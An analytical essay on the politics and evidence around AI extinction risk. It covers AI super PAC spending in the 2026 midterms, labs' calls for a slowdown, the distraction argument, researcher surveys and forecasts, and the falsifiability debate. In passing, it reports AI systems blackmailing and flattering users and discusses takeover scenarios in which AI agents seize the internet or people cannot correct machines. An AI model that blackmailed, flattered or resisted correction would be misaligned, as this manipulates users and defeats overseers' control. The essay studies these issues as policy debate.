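*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other big donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that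 the money not be used on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of the election filings gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

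AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) implies a similar figure of $80 million, since it counts $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries together, $170 million of it from crypto. Companies and donors gave considerably more than the committees spent on candidates, over $180 million counting both sides, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

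Much of the spending had little effect. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

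These donations are hard to reconcile with an industry-wide plot to use fear to get regulation. OpenAI is one of the two or three companies that would benefit most from a protective law, yet its president helped pay for the campaign against such laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes that campaign as an attempt to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

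*The Precautionary Empire*, from Andreessen's firm a16z, repeats the argument about Baptists and bootleggers and says the firm built its political programme to stop established companies from shutting out new ones. The firm could reasonably add that a start-up can't easily keep track of fifty different state laws, and that legislators who set a threshold can later lower it. But it opposed the RAISE Act, which spares start-ups, so protecting them can't be its only reason. If capture means an industry shaping rules for its own benefit, it also includes paying to have no state rules at all. Campaign Legal Center makes this complaint about both networks, because it thinks the donors on either side drown out everybody else.

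This evidence does less to undermine Sacks's narrower charge against Anthropic. Anthropic supported the state laws, and the network it backs outspent its opponents in New York. But Sacks would still have to identify a competitor that those laws would keep out, and Google, Meta and OpenAI can all afford to publish a safety policy.

### Agreements to slow down

The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 are a harder case for the labs' defenders than the state laws, because an agreement among competitors to produce less is what economists call a cartel.

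In his essay of September 12, Amodei argued for slowing down because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Musk was among those who agreed. Altman wrote that slowing down would be worth it and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

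A slowdown could be profitable for every lab that joined it. Suppose that two labs each spend $10 billion on a new model, and that customers divide evenly between them whether both labs spend the money or neither does. Each would be $10 billion better off if both stopped, but a lab that stopped alone would lose its customers. So the labs would have good reason to want an agreement even if AI were perfectly safe. They would have the same reason to want one if they were trying to avoid a 10 percent chance of killing everybody, so we can't infer their motive from the fact that they might profit.

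Anthropic had the most to protect, because by mid-November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked its best public model first, and a freeze would help keep it there. But Campaign Legal Center reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were each valued at close to $1 trillion. Investors pay that much because they expect rapid growth, which a slowdown would threaten.

Under a slowdown, OpenAI, whose best model Artificial Analysis ranked second, would give up its chance to overtake Anthropic but save a great deal of money. Ingham (2026), in *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, reports that OpenAI had just moved its stock-market listing to 2027, which meant it wouldn't have to explain a slowdown to new shareholders that autumn.

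Musk's company was further behind, and would gain most if its rivals slowed down and it didn't. This worry has a precedent. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and that none of them kept to it. Musk announced his own AI company that July. Developers outside an agreement, including the Chinese companies that give their models away, would also gain unless the agreement became international. Altman's request for coordination therefore makes sense on safety grounds, but companies trying to form a cartel would make the same request.

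On November 30 Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Four weeks earlier, Brockman's money was helping candidates who favoured light regulation.

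OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity falls in a fairly regular way as developers use more data and computing power in pretraining, so a limit on it would mainly restrain that stage.

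Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. This last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text.

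A limit on capability would favour companies that are behind, because the leader has to stop first and the others can catch up. At the moment it would therefore suit OpenAI better than Anthropic. It would suit both better than developers who give their models away, since anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Kaplan's criticism could also be self-interested, if Anthropic would do worse than OpenAI under a limit on perplexity. But Anthropic published its figures, which is some evidence against this, since a company looking only for an excuse could have praised the idea and kept its figures secret.

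A cynic might say that the companies had lost at the polls and now hoped their promises to each other would replace laws. Amodei's more flattering reason for not waiting for legislation is that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to act. Outside inspection would help show which explanation is right, because a lab worried about rivals cheating would almost certainly need it, while one that wanted only to protect its market share would gain little from letting strangers examine its unreleased models.

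### What the distraction argument has to show

James O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in Noema makes the most ambitious version of the distraction argument. He thinks that when people accept superintelligence as inevitable, they stop asking whether anybody should build it and leave a small group of technologists to decide the future. Questions about surveillance, discrimination and working conditions then look minor beside human survival. This complaint applies to optimistic predictions of superintelligence as much as to warnings about it.

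Lennard also finds the timing suspicious, because the executives called for a slowdown just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She says it doesn't matter what the executives believe, because talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. But the July break-ins are a simpler explanation of the timing, and Amodei gave them as one of his reasons.

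Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, talking about enormous future dangers instead of casting doubt on present ones. He also says Musk used the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to block a high-speed railway in California. But California began building the railway in 2015 anyway, and its years of delay have little to do with the hyperloop, so the example doesn't show that the attempt to distract people worked.

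Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the premises that an argument like this needs:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

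For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the more likely cause, and that it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction. Executives are prominent in debates over AI policy, as they are in other industries, but tobacco and energy executives used that position to play risks down. As for politicians, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

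Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention to one subject doesn't always reduce attention to another. They accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for somebody worried about discrimination but useless for preventing extinction.

Their case has weaknesses. They say nobody has shown that talk of extinction causes investment, but it could still do so. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk. A critic could also make a more modest argument. Attention is limited in some places, since a legislative committee has only so many days for hearings and a newspaper has one front page. The critic would need to show that warnings about extinction take up some of that space, and that whatever they replace deserved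 it more. The second point depends partly on how likely extinction is.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The samples, which they balanced for gender and political ideology, were:

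- Study 1, in February 2024: 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May 2024: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain.
- Study 3, in June 2024: 4,800 Americans.

In each study, Hoes and Gilardi divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about immediate risks, another read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

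People then rated different outcomes, including existential and immediate harms. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. This table shows the effect of reading about existential risk:

| What people rated | Study | Change in average rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
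| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale | 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.31 on a 1–10 scale | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale | 0.22 |
| | 3 | +0.14 on a 1–10 scale | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale | 0.71 |
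| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they ran many tests.

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm would have gone down, but only one did. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is the paper's best evidence for distraction, though its title doesn't reflect it. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. The figures for Study 3 imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the true effect there was probably no worse than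 a fall of 0.2 points.

Participants in every group in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. The study came more than two years before Coxon resigned, and five headlines are much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed the resignation.

The ratings also don't require people to choose among dangers, as they must when deciding how to spend their time. A person could remain just as worried about deepfakes after reading about extinction and still spend less time opposing them. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings and a petition among their 19 measures, but they based their published test of distraction on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that their result is evidence against individuals being distracted but doesn't settle what happens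 to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### Legislators, newsrooms and funders

Legislators and officials began to hear more about extinction in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a Nature editorial against talk of "AI doomsday", notes that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Kayser-Bril thinks this changed what officials meant by "AI risks". He says that American government documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 never listed the collapse of society among those risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement, and Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later.

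The 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* doesn't fit this account. It described an intelligence explosion that could leave humans "extinct at worst", but said such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. The European example is also doubtful. The EU's 2024 AI Act includes duties for the most capable models, but it also bans most software that reads emotions at work or school and regulates AI in hiring and lending. When the Commission proposed delaying some of these rules in 2025, it spoke mainly of costs to business, not of superintelligence.

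In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that stories about AI can narrow the policies that governments consider. They compare a text from Yudkowsky's institute, a manifesto by Andreessen and a statement from a group that studies present harms, and find that all three camps make the future look more fixed than it is. The comparison is useful, but it can't show how legislators spent their time. Oldenburg and Papyshev also credit researchers on present harms with influencing the AI Act, which suggests that the other camps hadn't kept those researchers from being heard.

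Some legislators have resisted the danger of distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee couldn't rule out a catastrophe, but called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. American states have also kept legislating on present harms. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about a hundred AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, and very few of them dealt with catastrophic risk. Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after he signed SB 53.

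The clearest example of crowding out comes from Britain. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. With a limited staff, the institute had to prioritize, and it chose hacking, weapons and loss of control. We don't know whether the government would have paid for an institute to study bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

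There is much less evidence about newsrooms. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or risen as talk of extinction increased. But search data reflect readers' curiosity and can't show which stories editors turned down. A proper test would count stories about deepfakes, data centres and discrimination before and after September 8, 2026, and compare the change with the trend in earlier months. The essays by Ball and Lennard would complicate the count, because both drew attention to present harms by complaining about the warnings.

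The warnings do not seem to have distracted voters from present harms. On November 3, eight weeks after Coxon's post, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Lennard could reply that the executives tried to distract people and failed. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public hatred of data centres and of systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". In his account, fear of extinction added to people's anger about present harms.

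Grunewald also found that organisations working on AI ethics were still raising money. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, used Britain's summit on AI safety, which focused on extreme risks, as an occasion to talk about present harms. In a London speech on November 1, 2023, the day the summit opened, she argued that these harms could be existential for the people who suffered them. She also announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest.

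This doesn't show what the foundations would have given otherwise. It is also unclear where the money for extinction research would have gone instead. The largest private funder of that research, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. If it stopped worrying about superintelligence, the money might do more for people at risk of malaria than for people turned down by hiring algorithms.

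## Whose judgement counts and what an extinction probability means

How much money and attention the danger of extinction deserves depends partly on how likely extinction is. Most of the figures people quote come from AI researchers. Critics say that building an AI system doesn't make anybody an expert on what it will do to society, and that numbers like Hubinger's 10 percent have no basis.

### Experts on what?

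Bernie Sanders told the BBC programme Newsnight that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give such warnings, and pointed to Hinton. Ball replies that Hinton, though eminent, also says things about AI and consciousness that make cognitive scientists despair. Ball is no more impressed by Demis Hassabis, who has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, and thinks people who develop drugs for a living know better.

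The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender judge companies' announcements in a similar way. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, they argue that the big claims of summer 2026 looked less impressive once specialists checked them. They say the break-ins were due to poor security and the mathematics was less original than it looked. Not every mathematician would accept their view of the mathematics. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an October headline from Le Monde about OpenAI's effect on mathematicians, "They have annihilated my field of research". But the principle of asking security specialists about break-ins and mathematicians about proofs is sensible.

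It is less obvious whom to ask about extinction. Milton Mueller thinks it shouldn't be computer scientists. He told Georgia Tech that they "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". He says they concentrate on how AI works, are overwhelmed by its success, and are bad at putting it in a social and historical context. The AI critic Gary Marcus complains more specifically that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields in which they expect the catastrophe to begin, and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* endorses his complaint. For example, someone who fears that AI will design a plague ought to know some biology.

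These objections weaken some of the insiders' claims more than others. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, he is talking about his own job. His probability that everybody will die is also a forecast about governments, armies and hospitals, and he has no special training in any of those. Judging the fourth step of the standard argument, that we cannot correct the machines, takes both technical and political knowledge, because it depends on whether a model would obey an order to stop and whether Congress would act on a warning.

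Social scientists would not necessarily make better forecasts either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and reported in 2005 that the average expert did little better than chance. Social scientists can also overlook historical context. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller had never, in four decades of studying information technology, seen any technology before AI hailed as a harbinger of doom, although those decades included the panic over the year-2000 bug.

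### What AI researchers told two surveys

Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Alexander gives results from the latest, which she ran in 2024 and published in 2026. It covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half thought the chance of AI bringing about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was at least 10 percent, and 72 percent thought safety research should have a higher priority.

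AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote for her research group, explains how she ran the very similar survey of 2023. She wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals, offered to pay them, and told them only that the subject was the future of AI progress. About 15 percent, or 2,778 people, took part. Each saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. One had no time limit, a second asked about the next 100 years, and the third asked only about extinction or disempowerment through humans losing control of AI. The median answer was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the other.

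The answers varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent for the version of the question with no time limit. That is more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of participants in 2023 gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2024 figure of "over half" was therefore not a dramatic change.

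Researchers who were frightened of AI may have been keener to answer. Self-selection of this kind can distort a result. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was about 50 percent. Grace checked for this by looking only at researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent, so campaigners can't have produced the result. But the same check helps the critics. If people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5 percent may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

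The wording of the question also affects the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections to the way Grace framed hers. In a different study, researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that somebody who meant 0.0001 percent would have written 0 or 1, not 5, and that she knows of only one study with this effect. She also concedes that some respondents were probably thinking of disasters short of extinction. A headline that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of human extinction therefore goes beyond what they said.

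Critics prefer a survey from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities, because this treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The team includes Jack Stilgoe, whom Ball quotes on smokescreens. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses, about 4 percent of those invited. The team sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into 51 categories, with up to three per answer.

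Only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. But no worry dominated, so this figure is weaker evidence that respondents dismiss the risk than it seems. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Fraud, the first item on Ball's own list of real dangers, got 0.9 percent, and environmental harm got 1.3 percent. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because more people worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values. That category got 4.0 percent, and human disempowerment got another 1.0 percent. Together with existential risk, these categories account for at most 8.4 percent of the answers.

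The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1 in 100. Many drivers would accept that figure, yet might well say that the cost or the traffic worries them most about driving. Similarly, a researcher can think AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster and worry most about the misinformation it is already producing. Optimists can hold such a belief too. In Grace's 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one.

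The comparison still seems odd. If I really thought there was a 10 percent chance of everybody dying, I would expect that to worry me most. The two samples differed, but not enough to explain the whole gap between "over half" and 3.4 percent. Perhaps many researchers think the danger is far off, or that they can do nothing about it. They may also not take their own probabilities very seriously.

Both surveys give some support to Alexander's argument that people outside the companies are just as concerned. In 2023 the median was at least 5 percent both for researchers in industry and for those in universities, and Karanam says that about the same share of each group named existential risk as their main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that people working in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI, which counts against the idea that the industry as a whole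 is spreading alarm. We can't infer much about Anthropic from either survey, because its staff would be a tiny part of the sample.

Researchers may have become more worried since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But a person could favour that because they worry about jobs or misinformation, without expecting extinction.

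### Professional forecasters

If AI researchers have no training in forecasting, we can ask people with a record of doing it well. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a round from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within a five-year period. These are the median expert's answers:

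| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement about danger is therefore about how fast AI will progress, although people also argued about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting in time.

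A catastrophe on this scale would kill at least 800 million people but fall far short of extinction, so the same experts should give extinction no higher a probability. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI a 3 percent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent for the next decade alone is far higher than any of these.

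Probability estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. In the 2026 round, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts answered questions in three rounds. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that.

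### What a 10 percent chance means

Talking Points Memo compares swapping extinction probabilities to a late-night dorm argument and asks where the numbers come from. Ball says Hubinger's estimate seems to come out of thin air, "which is not how probabilities work."

Some probabilities come from counting. If a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, we have good evidence that the chance of heads is about a half. We can't repeat the century and count the extinctions, so a p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person expects something. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested measuring this by the bets a person would accept. If your probability is 10 percent, you should think 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Ball is wrong if he means that every probability needs a count behind it. But a subjective probability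 should change with the evidence, so he is right to ask Hubinger what the evidence was.

A probability also means little until we know which event it refers to, by what date and on what conditions. Klainerman mentions two estimates that look comparable but aren't. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Suppose Williams thought the chance of effective action was one in two, and that it would cut the risk to 10 percent. His overall estimate would then be

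0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 percent.

We can score subjective probabilities when we find out what happened. A common method is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did it in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both terrible. One bad score proves little, but over hundreds of questions the average shows who forecasts well. Exaggerating doesn't help. If you really believe the chance is *q*, you should expect an average score of

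*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when you state *p* = *q*.

Scoring forecasts by their squared error doesn't work for extinction. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10 percent chance by 2036 and another gives it 0.1 percent. If it hasn't happened by then, the first person scores 0.01 and the second 0.000001, where lower is better. The second forecast would look better even if the true risk had been 10 percent and we had been lucky. If extinction has happened, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. People who had permanently lost control to AI could still calculate them, but it would be too late to help them.

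Betting has the same problem, though the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky partly got around it. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. The bet shows that Yudkowsky will risk money on his belief, but not how strong the belief is. The deal also amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, which someone who doesn't fear AI might accept.

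The best substitute is to score the same people on questions that will have answers soon, though these need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A good record on such questions also may not carry over to forecasts about extinction. When the institute later checked the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how much long-term danger they saw.

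### Multiplying the steps

One way to make a p(doom) easier to understand is to give a probability for each step of the standard argument and multiply them. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The numbers in this table are invented, and the low and high columns differ from the middle one by only 0.1 at each step.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
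| Machines pass human ability | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| They speed up their own improvement | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Their aims differ from ours | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| We cannot correct them | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **All four steps** | **4.2%** | **9.6%** | **18.9%** |

Few people could say confidently whether they would give the third step a probability of 0.5 or 0.6. But if they lean the same way at every step, the final answer in the high column is more than four times that in the low column. With a difference of 0.2 at each step, the answer ranges from 1.4 to 34 percent. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but a person who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about the others.

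Multiplying probabilities can also mislead people into thinking the danger is small. If you divide any story into ten steps and give each a generous-sounding 0.8, the product is only 11 percent. Yudkowsky has complained about this for years. People also forget to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps. Someone who thinks we could easily correct a misaligned AI may be picturing today's chatbots, when the fourth step is about a machine that has already surpassed us and is improving fast.

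The table also leaves out other routes to disaster. For example, machines might surpass us without speeding up their own improvement. In the middle column, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. We would then have more time to correct them. If their aims differed from ours with probability 0.5, and we failed to correct them with probability 0.1, this route would add 1.6 percentage points. On the other hand, the four steps lead only to a loss of control. To get a probability of extinction, we would have to multiply the result by the chance that the machines then killed everybody.

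### Whether to give a number at all

Defenders of these estimates say we can't avoid making them. Grace argues that every policy decision already relies on a guess about the future. A government that lets companies build superintelligence as fast as they can is acting as if the danger were small, even if no minister ever puts a number on it. She thinks it is better to hear the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than to rely on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She doesn't think the forecasts are very reliable, and says they are more a reason to study the problem urgently than a reason to act on the exact figures.

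This is a good answer to people who refuse to give a number and then act as if it were zero, but a person can refuse without acting that way. Newport, despite his doubts about superintelligence, wants the government to intervene in the labs. People can also give a range. If an engineer told an airline that a new plane had a 4 to 19 percent chance of crashing, the airline would ground it without asking for a more exact figure.

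The engineer's range, however, would come from testing parts and studying earlier crashes. The range in the table comes from numbers that anybody could have made up. Once a number is in a headline, readers can't tell the difference. "Ten percent" sounds like a measurement, and people leave out its date and conditions when they repeat it. Hubinger said his figure was a personal estimate, but a newspaper reader could easily take it for Anthropic's finding. If he published his probability for each step with his reasons, other people could at least see which step they disagreed with and ask an expert on that step.

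## What the technical evidence supports and whether the warnings can be tested

Reasons for each step would help only if some event could show that they were wrong. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen called the belief in AI doom unscientific and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how we could tell that we were entering a danger zone.

The philosopher Karl Popper made this kind of test famous in the 1930s. He argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out, as "all swans are white" rules out a black swan. By that standard, the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is falsifiable, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived. But nobody should run that test if there is a fair chance the claim is true. Andreessen can reasonably ask for a safer test that gives an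 answer sooner.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a way to test their warnings. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs. Critics tell them this work will destroy the world, so they are partly defending themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training gives an AI strange preferences that nobody chose, much as evolution gave people a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues ask what this predicts about the models we already have. Millions of people use chatbots every day, and hardly anyone catches one planning to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a friendly chatbot tells us little, because its makers kept training it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker's homemade cookies might also be part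 of a plot to poison the office, but that without specific evidence of a plot we should assume they are not.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. We trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, including that very few are poisoners, but we have no such record for machines more capable than we are.

Barnett and colleagues have a stronger point about the bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares do count as evidence, which includes blackmail by Claude, flattery by ChatGPT, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues point out that people also blackmail and flatter each other, and some admire Hitler, so "human drives" would explain it better.

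One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the drives don't have to be alien. A person who became superintelligent could also be very dangerous, by wanting things that other people don't. This seems right, because the third step of the standard argument requires only that the machines' aims differ from ours. However, the reply gives up the claim that the drives would be alien, which Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize.

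Another reader argued that some failures won't appear until models are very capable, so it is silly to dismiss a logical argument for lack of evidence. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a hundred tonnes without loading it, but only by relying on a theory of steel that has passed many smaller tests. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has similarly made successful predictions about weaker systems. They don't expect anybody to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable models friendly.

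Critics complain that Yudkowsky can't describe the path to disaster. He has long replied that a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. That is true, but the beginner's confidence comes from the results of thousands of earlier games.

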